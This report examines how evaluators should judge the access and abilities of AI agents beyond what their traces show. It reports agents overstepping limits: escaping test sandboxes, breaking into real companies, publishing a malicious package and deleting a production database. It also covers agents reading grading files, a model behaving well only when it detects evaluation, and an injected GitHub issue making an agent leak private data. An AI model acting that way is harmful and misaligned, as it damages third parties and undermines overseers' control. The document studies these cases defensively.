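# Access and Abilities an AI Agent Had but Was Not Seen to Use: How Evaluators Should Reason About Them

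## What does it mean for an agent to have a capability it did not use?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, an email account or a database. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next call. In almost any run, the agent does only a small part of what its tools, passwords and underlying model would allow. Evaluators, who judge whether an agent is safe to use, can watch what it did but have to work out by other means what else it could have done.

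*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an everyday example. A programmer keeps code on GitHub, a website that stores each software project in its own repository, and connects a coding assistant to the account through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for how agents find and call tools. The programmer asks the assistant to summarise one repository's open issues, which are the bug reports and requests people have filed there. The job takes two read-only tools. The assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the programmer can reach. Suppose the assistant returns a correct summary and touches nothing else.

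The surplus comes from the assistant's credential, the data that authorizes whoever presents it to act on a service. Here the credential is a token, a long string that works much like a password. As GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains, a "classic" token can access every repository that its owner can, and the owner can limit it only by broad categories. With a "fine-grained" token, the owner can choose specific repositories and allow, for example, reading but not writing. The assistant in the example holds a classic token. A fine-grained token would have been enough for the summary and blocked nearly everything else, though it would still have included read access to every public repository on GitHub.

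Each run leaves a trace, which records the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results in order. Output review means judging an agent by its final answer or its trace. In the example, a reviewer finds an accurate summary and a trace in which the assistant read some issues. The reviewer is right to pass what the assistant did in this run, but the trace provides no evidence about the 16 tools that can write.

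### Access and ability

The assistant could be said to have had "the capability" to overwrite the programmer's code, but the word means different things in computer security and machine learning. In computer security, a capability is a form of authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it in its glossary as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to access some object. A program that holds the ticket has the capability even if it is too badly written to use it. In machine learning, a capability is a competence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophical literature, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried".

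Writers on agents do not keep to either usage. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents inside organisations, counts executing code and altering an agent's permissions as capabilities, but not the system's components or design. Two safety documents can therefore give the same facts about an agent but differ on which capabilities it has.

*Access* is the set of actions that an agent's tools, credentials and network connections let it perform, whether or not it performs them. *Ability* is what the model can succeed at when it has the necessary access and tries. The classic token affects the agent's access, but whether the model could use the write tools to rework a payment system without breaking it depends on its ability. *Latent capability* covers both access the agent did not use and ability it did not show.

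Evaluators need different evidence for access and ability. An administrator can look up most of an agent's access in configuration files and change it in an afternoon. Ability depends largely on what the model learned in training, so evaluators have to test for it, and nobody can remove it by revoking a token.

### From ability to behaviour

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, November 2023) explains how ability and access combine to produce what an AI system does. It came from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and it starts from a system's effects on the world and traces their causes backwards. Training gives a system *absolute capabilities*, which are all the behaviours it could exhibit under any circumstances, and *propensities*, which are tendencies to exhibit some behaviours over others.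 Deployment adds *available affordances*, which are the resources and opportunities in the system's surroundings through which it can affect anything, such as an internet connection. The affordances determine which absolute capabilities the system can use, and the propensities make some of the remaining behaviours more likely than others. Together they produce the behaviour that an observer sees. Earlier causes include the training data and computing power, and the company's decisions about security, training and release.

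The framework divides capability according to circumstances. A model in cold storage keeps its *absolute* capability to act as a chatbot, though it can do nothing until someone loads it. *Contextual* capabilities are those a system could exercise right now, so a system that has learned to browse the web but has no internet connection also lacks the contextual capability to browse. *Reachable* capabilities add whatever the system could obtain from its current situation. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could use a browser to find a calculator. An agent's initial tools may thus understate what it can do, since it can use some tools to get others.

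In this scheme, a system's absolute capabilities and its affordances can change independently. Connecting a system to the internet greatly expands its affordances without adding to its absolute capabilities. Training a model offline on a fixed body of text increases its capabilities but gives it no new affordances. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine any proposal to widen a system's affordances, even if the model itself stays the same. They also count prompts and attached databases as part of the system, so a model with no skill at hacking may acquire some if its prompt includes the manual for an attack tool. Capability then depends on both the model and the material it is given, which makes the line between capability and access less clear than the definitions suggest.

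Propensity is how likely a model is to take a given kind of action when it has the ability and the opportunity. The older chatbot GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content, but users could get that content with a "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get around the refusals. The model had the ability all along, so its refusals were evidence only about its propensity. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers examine a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities.

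*Opportunity* is a narrower term than "affordance". It means a run in which the agent had access and also encountered an occasion to use it. The coding assistant had write access throughout its run, but if nothing in the issues gave the assistant a reason to change the code, the run provides very little evidence about what it would do if it had one.

### Granted, reachable and exercised access

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for tracking what an agent can touch at each step of a task, divides access further. It keeps separate records of the authority that the agent requires now, will require later, has been granted, can reach and has exercised. *Granted* access is what somebody explicitly permitted. *Reachable* access is what the agent could do at a given moment by any route. *Exercised* access is what it did. In the repository example, the programmer granted a token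 with a broad scope, the token made about 40 tools reachable across all the repositories, and the assistant exercised two of them on one repository. Parkinson and colleagues later give their imaginary programmer 50 repositories, so by a crude count that pairs every tool with every repository, the assistant used 2 of about 2,000 combinations.

Reachable access can exceed granted access because programs act for one another. Miller and Shapiro illustrated the distinction in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not, but Alice is willing to send Bob copies. Bob therefore has what they call authority to read the file, even though inspecting his own permissions would not reveal it. Parkinson and colleagues similarly define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the deployment to do, directly or through a credential or tool server within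 its reach. They mention credentials stored inside tools, tokens kept by tool servers, and "confused deputies", which are programs that a caller can induce to use powers the caller lacks.

An agent can also have less access than its permissions suggest. A GitHub token may carry an administrator's scope for an organisation, but it confers no administrative power if the person it belongs to is not an owner of that organisation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, describe an agent that has permission to publish posts on a social media site but no means of getting to the site, and another that can open and read the site but lacks permission to post. Whether the second agent can post depends on how the operator imposes the restriction. It cannot if the site's software rejects the post, but it can if the only barrier is a sentence in its instructions, in which case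 the operator is relying on the agent's propensity to follow them.

Even the list of tools an agent can see is an unreliable guide to what it can do. GitHub (2026) updated the server that presents its functions to agents so that it hides any tool a classic token's scopes do not cover. For a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub refuses forbidden calls when the agent makes them. A reviewer who counted visible tools could easily conclude that an agent with a tightly restricted fine-grained token can do more than an agent with a broader classic token.

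Working out reachable access is laborious. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X by any means requires checking whether O'Hara has access to the file, then whether O'Hara could change the list of people who do, then whether O'Hara could change who may change that list, and so on. Miller and Shapiro add that a cautious analysis of this kind can reliably rule access out, but otherwise can show only that access may be possible. Granted and reachable access are the same in Yu and colleagues' simulation, because they built it without any way for one program to lend its authority to another. In a real deployment, they write, an auditor would have to reconstruct the reachable set from active tokens, cached sessions and delegated credentials. The auditor should leave the model's skill out of that reconstruction, because a route that the present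 model would never find is still open and its successor may find it.

### Least privilege

Security engineers' standard remedy for surplus access is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, makes improper uses of a privilege less likely, and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. An agent that holds or uses more access than its task requires is *over-privileged*. The coding assistant was over-privileged from the moment it received the token, and its good conduct afterwards does not change that.

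The principle of least privilege is easier to state than to apply. Miller and Shapiro pointed out that it might mean least permission or least authority, which are very different. Their example is the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. On the common operating systems of the time, it ran with all of its user's authority and could have read the user's email without breaking any of the system's rules.

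Setting permissions for an agent is harder than for Solitaire because the agent's job keeps changing. After the summary, the programmer may ask the assistant to fix a failing build (the automated process that assembles and tests the code), which requires write access. The next task may involve a different repository. A fixed set of permissions that covers all three tasks gives the agent more access than any one of them needs, while a set limited to one task forces the agent to keep asking the programmer for approval. Parkinson and colleagues propose that agents borrow additional authority for short periods at a visible cost. They present this as a research agenda and have not yet tested it on working agents.

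### Four reasons for the same clean record

When an agent doesn't take an action, it may lack the access, ability, propensity or occasion to do so. These cases can look alike in a trace, because the action is missing from all of them, but they differ in what would have to change for the agent to take it.

| Why the action did not happen | Example | A stronger model replaces the old one | The task changes | A hostile instruction arrives |
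|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access without ability | The token allows edits to code that is too intricate for the model to edit correctly | Can supply the ability | Leaves ability as it was | Can add some know-how |
| Ability without access | The model can browse the web, but the agent has no connection | Opens no connection | May lead the operator to open one | Opens no connection by itself |
| Access and ability, low propensity | The agent could delete a file and does not | Can raise or lower the propensity | Can make deletion part of the job | Can prompt the deletion |
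| Access, ability and propensity, no occasion | The agent would obey an instruction hidden in an issue, but no issue contains one | Creates no occasion | Can bring the agent to one | Is itself the occasion |

An agent that lacks the skill to use its access properly can still do harm with it. Editing intricate code correctly takes skill, but deleting it may take a single call, and a clumsy edit does damage too. The agent's abilities can also change while its permissions stay the same. If an operator moves the assistant to a newer model and keeps the same access token, the new model may be able to use access that was useless to the old one. Anything evaluators had learned about propensities would still describe only the old model.

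A new task can give an agent a reason to use access it already had but did not need. Suppose an assistant has written a hundred faultless summaries for a programmer, using a token that also grants write access. If the programmer then asks it to fix the build, the model and the token are the same as before, but the assistant now needs some of that write access. The record of summaries includes no run in which the assistant had a reason to use it.

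Hostile instructions can act fastest, because an outsider can supply them in the middle of an innocent task. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration, using repositories set up for the purpose, in which a user asked an agent only to look at a public repository's open issues. An issue planted there led the agent to copy the user's private data into a public pull request. Reading the issue had changed neither the agent's access token nor its model. The agent may have had almost no propensity to publish private data unprompted, but it was evidently more likely to do so on a stranger's instructions, and a test of its unprompted behavior would not have measured that. Parkinson and colleagues note that a token with read access to only that repository would have prevented the attack, whatever the model was disposed to do.

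## Why can a review of outputs not show what an agent could have done?

The argument that output review cannot settle how risky an agent is rests on three premises:

1. A reviewer who reads an agent's answer or trace sees what the agent did.
2. The same actions are compatible with very different sets of reachable actions.
3. The harm an agent could do in later runs depends on what it can reach.

The premise that reviewers see only what happened follows from the definition of output review, though a trace does give some information about what the agent could have done. The agent evidently could do anything it did, and if a service refused one of its calls, that particular action was unavailable to it. A trace therefore shows whether an action was possible for only a few actions. The other two premises need more support.

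### Two deployments with the same trace

Suppose two programmers connect the same coding assistant to GitHub and ask it to summarise the open issues of the same public repository. One gives it the classic token from the earlier example. The other gives it a fine-grained token that can only read issues, an example GitHub (2022) used when it introduced these tokens. Each assistant calls the same two tools, receives the same issues and writes the same summary. The traces are identical because neither includes the token. Yet the first assistant could have rewritten code across dozens of repositories, while the second could not have changed anything. The list of visible tools would not help the reviewer either, because it does not show what a fine-grained token allows.

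Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *SINGED*, a benchmark for agents that run third-party software, that a reviewer who sees only final answers cannot distinguish a compromised run from a clean one if both start from the same request and input and return the same correct output. The reviewer's verdict can depend only on what the reviewer sees, plus perhaps some chance, so any given verdict is as likely for one run as for the other. If each run was equally likely to be the compromised one, no method of review can identify it more than half the time. The same reasoning applies to whole traces when two deployments produce the same one. A more careful reviewer, or a more capable AI reviewer, would do no better without additional information.

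Yu and colleagues deliberately produced matching records. They wrote 12 short workflows and replayed the same calls under four permission policies. The first gave the agent every permission in the relevant domain. The second gave it every permission the task would need, from start to finish. The third added each permission when the agent first needed it and never took it back. The fourth granted each permission for a single step. All the required calls went through under every policy.

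Yu and colleagues compared the policies by counting the permissions the agent held but did not need at each step and adding up the counts. In a three-step task that reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, an agent that holds all three permissions throughout has two surplus permissions at every step, for a total of 6. If it gains permissions as it goes and keeps them, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and if it borrows them one at a time, the total is 0. Across the 12 workflows, the four policies' totals averaged about 117, 26, 13 and 0. The calls were identical under all four policies, so nobody could have recovered these differences from the calls.

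A second experiment by Yu and colleagues bears on whether reachable access affects harm. They gave a small language model, Qwen2 7B, a simulated email task in which it had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In some runs, they planted an instruction in the delivery receipt telling the model to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to send it in all 12 of those runs. The message went out in the nine runs where the model still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. Access alone made the difference between the attempts that succeeded and those that failed, which is what the third premise requires. The experiment covered only one model, one task and one planted instruction, so it cannot show how often this happens.

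### Four meanings of "did not visibly use"

When a reviewer reports that an agent did not visibly use some access, the agent may never have used it at all. If the assistant with the classic token does not use the write tools, that is good evidence that the task does not need write access and that the programmer can withdraw it, but it does not show how the assistant would behave if it had a reason to write.

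To establish even this much, the reviewer needs a record of which permissions were active at the time. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the software around the model log the active permission, any approval behind it and the time of each action, in a store that the agent cannot edit. They cite a replay of existing agent logs that rarely included approvals and never timestamps. The record must also identify the run, because a display name such as "coder" can cover different model versions, sessions and permission sets (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). Some services already keep part of this information. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists a token's identifier and scopes among the fields that log entries can contain.

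A record of permissions can omit abilities that its author doesn't know about. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that whoever issues an agent's credentials can measure only the authority they issued, which may be less than the agent can exercise. PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, kept a token that it had created to add and remove web domains. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that nobody there knew the token could also delete the company's production data, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. An inventory based on what PocketOS knew would have omitted that ability. Similarly, in several cybersecurity tests in 2026, nobody had realised that the agents could reach the internet.

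An agent can also use access without leaving anything in the record the reviewer reads. One software practitioner in the interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted a log of every command an agent ran as an audit trail. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) explain why such a log may not be enough. If an agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, its trace contains a single command, with no mention of the files or the computer that received them. AgentSpy therefore runs the agent in an isolated environment and records network traffic and system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system). Bühler and colleagues had a coding agent attempt 77 tasks three times each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, and in 7% it read the files the benchmark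 uses for grading.

An agent's choice of software can hide misuse in the same way. Xu and colleagues offered agents three similar tools for ordinary jobs such as removing personal details from a document. All three returned the correct file, but one also did something forbidden, such as transmitting the original. In one set of trials, every output was correct, yet agents ran the forbidden tool in 27 of the 60 runs that listed it first.

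Fuller logs catch much more of this activity. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs, including the reuse of an old approval and a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while their full record revealed 98.3%. They designed both the faults and the record, so the higher figure is probably a best case, and they acknowledge that an attacker could steer an agent into a channel that nobody logs. AgentSpy also has a limit when an agent asks a remote server to act with the server's credentials, because it does not observe what happens on that server.

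More reassuringly, the agent may have noticed an opportunity and declined it. Suppose an issue contains an instruction to publish the programmer's private code, and the assistant identifies the instruction as suspicious in its reasoning, then continues with the summary. This run is evidence of a low propensity to obey such instructions, because the assistant had the chance to obey. Without seeing the reasoning, a reviewer could not distinguish this run from one in which the assistant overlooked the instruction.

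However, a model's reasoning is an unreliable record. Bühler and colleagues note that some model providers return it encrypted, so the trace shows only the model's actions. Even when the reasoning is readable, the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Asking it to explain itself later does not solve the problem, because it may invent a rationale instead of reporting how it decided. A reviewer also cannot assume that the model noticed only what its reasoning mentions.

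Finally, the agent may have tried to use the access and failed. In the email experiment, the expired permission blocked Qwen2's second message, and Qwen2 then archived the original and finished its task. A reviewer who checked only whether the required steps were complete would have passed the run. A blocked attempt is evidence that the restriction worked against that call, but also that the agent has some propensity to make it. If an agent made no attempt, a reviewer would have less reason to worry about its propensity but no test of the restriction.

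Logs of refused calls can distinguish these cases, especially when the service keeps them. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* describes a type of entry with fields for the request, the status code and the token's scopes. Such an entry would not include the agent's purpose, and an agent that mistyped a repository's name could produce the same refusal as one that was looking for secrets. The service's logs also omit calls that the agent's own software blocks and calls that the agent does not make because it expects a refusal.

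### Good conduct as evidence of good dispositions

A defender of output review could accept all this and reply that the reviewer is judging the agent rather than its token. An agent that has behaved well a hundred times probably has good dispositions, so what it can reach matters less. If a model's propensity to misuse access were negligible in every situation, how much it could reach would indeed make little difference.

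In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he can be confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, even though Bob has never had the chance. But that confidence rests on long acquaintance with Bob and a lifetime's experience of other people. A hundred issue summaries cover one kind of situation and support conclusions only about it. Carlsmith thinks the inference is much harder to make about advanced AI, because developers cannot safely test how a system behaves when it has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

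In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, seven language model versions never ran the bad tool as long as harmless alternatives were available. When the researchers removed the alternatives, the same seven ran it in 55 of 175 trials. The models may have failed to inspect the code closely rather than knowingly accepted a harmful effect. Either way, their clean record had depended partly on the alternatives, and a reviewer would have been wrong to credit it entirely to good judgement.

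Reviewing outputs is even less informative if a model can recognise a test. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves under stated assumptions that a finite set of passed tests cannot then distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it detects evaluation. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. The proof and the example show that this is possible, but they don't indicate how common such models are.

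Even an accurate count of incidents depends on both how an agent behaves and how often it had the chance to misbehave. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of self-driving cars. A fleet that covers more miles, or harder ones, has more chances to crash, so its crash count alone does not measure its safety. For an agent, the equivalent of miles is the number of runs in which it had a chance to misuse its access. Operators rarely know that number, and for the hundred summaries it could be zero. Evaluators can use the number of clean runs to calculate an upper limit on the rate of misuse, but the limit applies only to runs like those in the sample.

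The objection holds when future conditions resemble past ones. Carlsmith points out that an AI system does not need to behave safely in every dangerous situation, only in the ones it will meet. If next month's issues come from the same trusted colleagues and the model stays the same, the summaries are directly relevant evidence. Santos-Grueiro also regards passing behavioural tests as necessary, though insufficient, evidence of alignment. Observed misconduct would be strong evidence against an agent, so a clean record at least removes that reason for concern.

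### Access that nobody uses

Access does no harm while nobody uses it, but an agent may start using it when the agent, task or inputs change. The PocketOS token did no reported harm until 24 April 2026. That day, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when an unexpected mismatch between credentials led it to search unrelated files. It found the token, which the task had not called for, and used it to delete the company's production database and the backups stored with it.

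Less dramatic cases follow the same pattern. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too, without exceeding its permissions. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted data from a customer's live database while working in development. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's response included automatically separating development databases from live ones, which reduces what an agent can reach whether or not its behaviour improves.

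Strangers can also exploit access that an agent has not been using, as Invariant Labs showed with its planted GitHub issue. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden instructions on GitHub, therefore recommends withholding any secrets and write access that agents reading issues do not need. An agent that sorts issues only needs to read and label them, so a token that can also change code mainly benefits an attacker.

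A more capable model can also use access that had gone unused. The PocketOS agent had to search for a credential, recognise what it was and work out how to use it. A less capable agent with the same access would probably have stopped at the first error, and the token would have done no harm.

Service providers treat idle credentials as a hazard. GitHub, for example, automatically removes personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year. But the rule applies to the whole token, so if an assistant uses a classic token every week to summarise issues, GitHub keeps the token, including all the write permissions the assistant has never used.

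Still, some surplus access is more dangerous than the rest, and removing it has drawbacks. A token that expires when the task ends cannot be used in a later task or by a later model, and unused permission to read public pages poses very little risk. Narrow permissions mean more requests for approval, and Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. If users approve nearly everything, an operator who replaces broad access with frequent prompts may slow the work down and gain little protection.

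## What happened when test agents had internet access nobody knew about?

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that agents in some of its cybersecurity tests had been able to reach the open internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built those tests, had known about this access. PocketOS, by contrast, had known that its token existed but was wrong about what the token could do.

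The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a machine in a simulated network and find a piece of information, the flag, that the tester has hidden there. Anthropic runs these tests before it releases a model, and it leaves off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the model can do. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

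The agents could reach the internet, although nobody had explicitly granted or forbidden access. The prompts described a barrier that did not exist and set no limits on where the agents could look for the flag. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection from its container, while an internal research model got out through the machines it was supposed to attack. An inspection of only the research model's container might therefore have found nothing wrong.

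By September, Anthropic had counted four incidents in seven runs, which it set out in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Before the agent went outside | What it did there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and its command to abort the task failed | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's information |
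| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Copied user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | It planned to reach its target through a public software repository | Published a malicious package that 15 outside machines installed, then used one firm's leaked credentials |
| Internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one company's system and stopped after recognising that the company was real |

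### The searches

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to begin its own review on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. Unlike OpenAI's models, which had gained their access, Anthropic's already had it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which, it said, Claude could have obtained internet access, and the three incidents involved six of those runs.

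The earliest of the six dated from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts, but the company explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run.

The July search was incomplete, though it had looked thorough. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agents missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found it in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The set contained the fourth incident, which was the oldest and dated from January 2026. The access had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months.

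Anthropic then searched a much larger and broader set of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity and sub-agent logs. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that this flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

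The scan found the known cases again, which is a useful but small check. There were only seven such runs, all long and destructive, so finding them is weak evidence that the scan would catch a brief or quiet intrusion. The phrase "similar or greater severity" also does not rule out less severe incidents. In a separate review of its recent internal tests, Anthropic found that models had used various faults in its test enclosures, though none had led to a break-in outside.

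### Looking for use and listing access

All of these searches looked for signs that an agent had used the internet. To make an inventory of access, evaluators would instead work out which test environments had a path to the internet and when, then list every run that took place in them during those periods. The list would include a run in which the agent solved its puzzle in twenty minutes and never tried to connect to anything. The 481-million scan would probably miss that run, since the transcript might contain no outside address to flag.

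The scan can also produce false positives. Web addresses appear in transcripts for many reasons, and simulated networks contain plenty of realistic ones. The 9.2 million flagged transcripts are worth reading, but many may have come from agents with no connection, so the figure is not an estimate of how many agents were online.

The July figure of 141,006 is closer to an inventory, because Anthropic chose those runs based on what Claude could have reached. But in September Anthropic said it had "believed" Claude could have obtained access in those runs, and the missed set shows that such beliefs were unreliable. In its accounts of these incidents, Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs that really had a connection or the size of the missed set.

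A proper inventory of runs by environment might have been feasible, because all four incidents took place in environments from one supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the affair as a supply-chain problem for that reason. The inventory would have grouped the January run with the later ones, whatever the transcripts contained. But old environments may have been changed or deleted since the agents used them, and a configuration file records what its author intended, which in this case was a sealed network.

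The rules Anthropic adopted in August rely less on intentions. Testers are to verify that an environment is sealed before each evaluation begins. They should also have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second enclosure, and tell it to stop and report if it finds one. This directly measures, in advance, what the model can reach. It can still miss a route that the model fails to find, but a tester who had tried to load a public web page from the Opus 4.7 container would presumably have discovered the problem in January or April rather than July.

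### Six in 141,006

The six runs are 0.004% of the 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This would be the rate at which Claude misuses an internet connection only if every run in the group had been connected, and nobody has published evidence that they were. If 1,000 had been connected, the rate among them would be 0.6%, and if 100 had been, it would be 6%.

The fraction does give a lower bound on the rate of serious misuse per connected run. At most 141,006 runs in that group were connected, and there were at least six serious incidents among them, so the rate was at least 0.004%. The available figures give no upper bound. The fourth incident can't simply be added to the six, because it came from a set of unknown size. Dividing seven by 481 million would be even worse, because that total includes vast numbers of runs that had nothing to do with hacking or the faulty environments.

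An agent with internet access also had little reason to leave the exercise if the exercise was going well. In three of the four incidents, the agent went outside the exercise after its target had become unreachable or it had failed to find the flag. The incident rate would therefore be better calculated over only the connected runs in which the assigned route had failed, which are probably much fewer than all connected runs.

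The six runs are also not independent of one another, because four were attempts at the same exercise and all four agents mistook the same real company for the fictional one. If Irregular's staff had picked a different name for the fictional company, the count might have been two.

When evaluators know which runs had internet access, they can calculate how often agents misused it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a hacking exercise in July 2026 and deliberately left the internet on in all 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of them. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

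These percentages should not replace the missing ones. AISI counted attempts that failed, while Anthropic's six runs all involved successful break-ins. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, and one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced each other. Still, 21% is a share of runs in which the model is known to have had the connection. It is thousands of times higher than 0.004%, and much of that gap could come from the difference in denominators.

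### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic went back to three of the incident transcripts to learn how the models behave once they have both the access and a reason to use it. Its researchers cut each transcript at a chosen point, sometimes edited what the model had just seen, and had the model continue from there many times, a method they call resampling. Another AI model then graded whether the model took the harmful action in each continuation.

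For Opus 4.7, they picked moments around its attack on the real company and compared four versions.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
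| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, apparently because the model had already accepted this. When the researchers interrupted the transcript to ask, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the system. It had inferred permission because the system was reachable and had the right name. When asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

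So both the access and the missing prohibition contributed to this model's behavior. The prompt stated that there was no internet but didn't include instructions for what to do if the agent found some. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions of the environment. Judging by the last row of the table, that change alone might have prevented the four Opus 4.7 runs.

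Results for Mythos 5 give less reason to rely on instructions. When the researchers reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. The incident runs lasted 10 to 34 hours and involved hundreds or thousands of actions, so a rule stated once at the start could have had much less effect by the time it was needed.

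Mythos 5 also responded differently to evidence that it was online. In continuations from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time without such evidence and 88% of the time with it. It went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only a flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet cut the rate of following the original plan to 0%, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

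The internal research model's behaviour seemed encouraging in July. It had recognised a real company and stopped without being told to, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might be responding more appropriately. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so it usually would not have shown the same restraint at that point. It might still have stopped later, and Anthropic is unsure whether repeated chances to stop would have raised the overall likelihood that it did.

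The same model behaved much better when it had a way to quit. When it was told that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, it did so every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software had prevented it. How these agents used their internet connection depended partly on what other options they had.

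### Simulated copies of the incidents

Resampling starts the model partway through a run that is already going wrong. To test models from the beginning of a run, Anthropic built an exercise, set on a simulated internet, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It then counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, which included breaking into a third party's system, planting a malicious package, faking an identity or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

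An automated tester ran these exercises and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The models that misbehaved had also correctly written that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic therefore trusts the comparison between Mythos 5 and the newer models more than the absolute figures, but treats even that ranking with some caution.

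Opus 4.7's results varied widely with the set-up. It acted against the real company in 69% of replays but took a severely harmful action in 22% of the simulated runs. The two figures come from different starting points and use different definitions of harm, so neither can be treated as the model's overall propensity to cause harm.

Every simulated run gave the agent internet access and an occasion to use it, so the number of opportunities is known. The simulations don't measure how often an agent in ordinary work faces an impossible task while it has an open connection, and Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know.

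Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to attack anything. Its own tests only partly support this, because some models also did it in simulated software and data engineering jobs. When a job could not be finished without crossing the sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Monitors run after the fact

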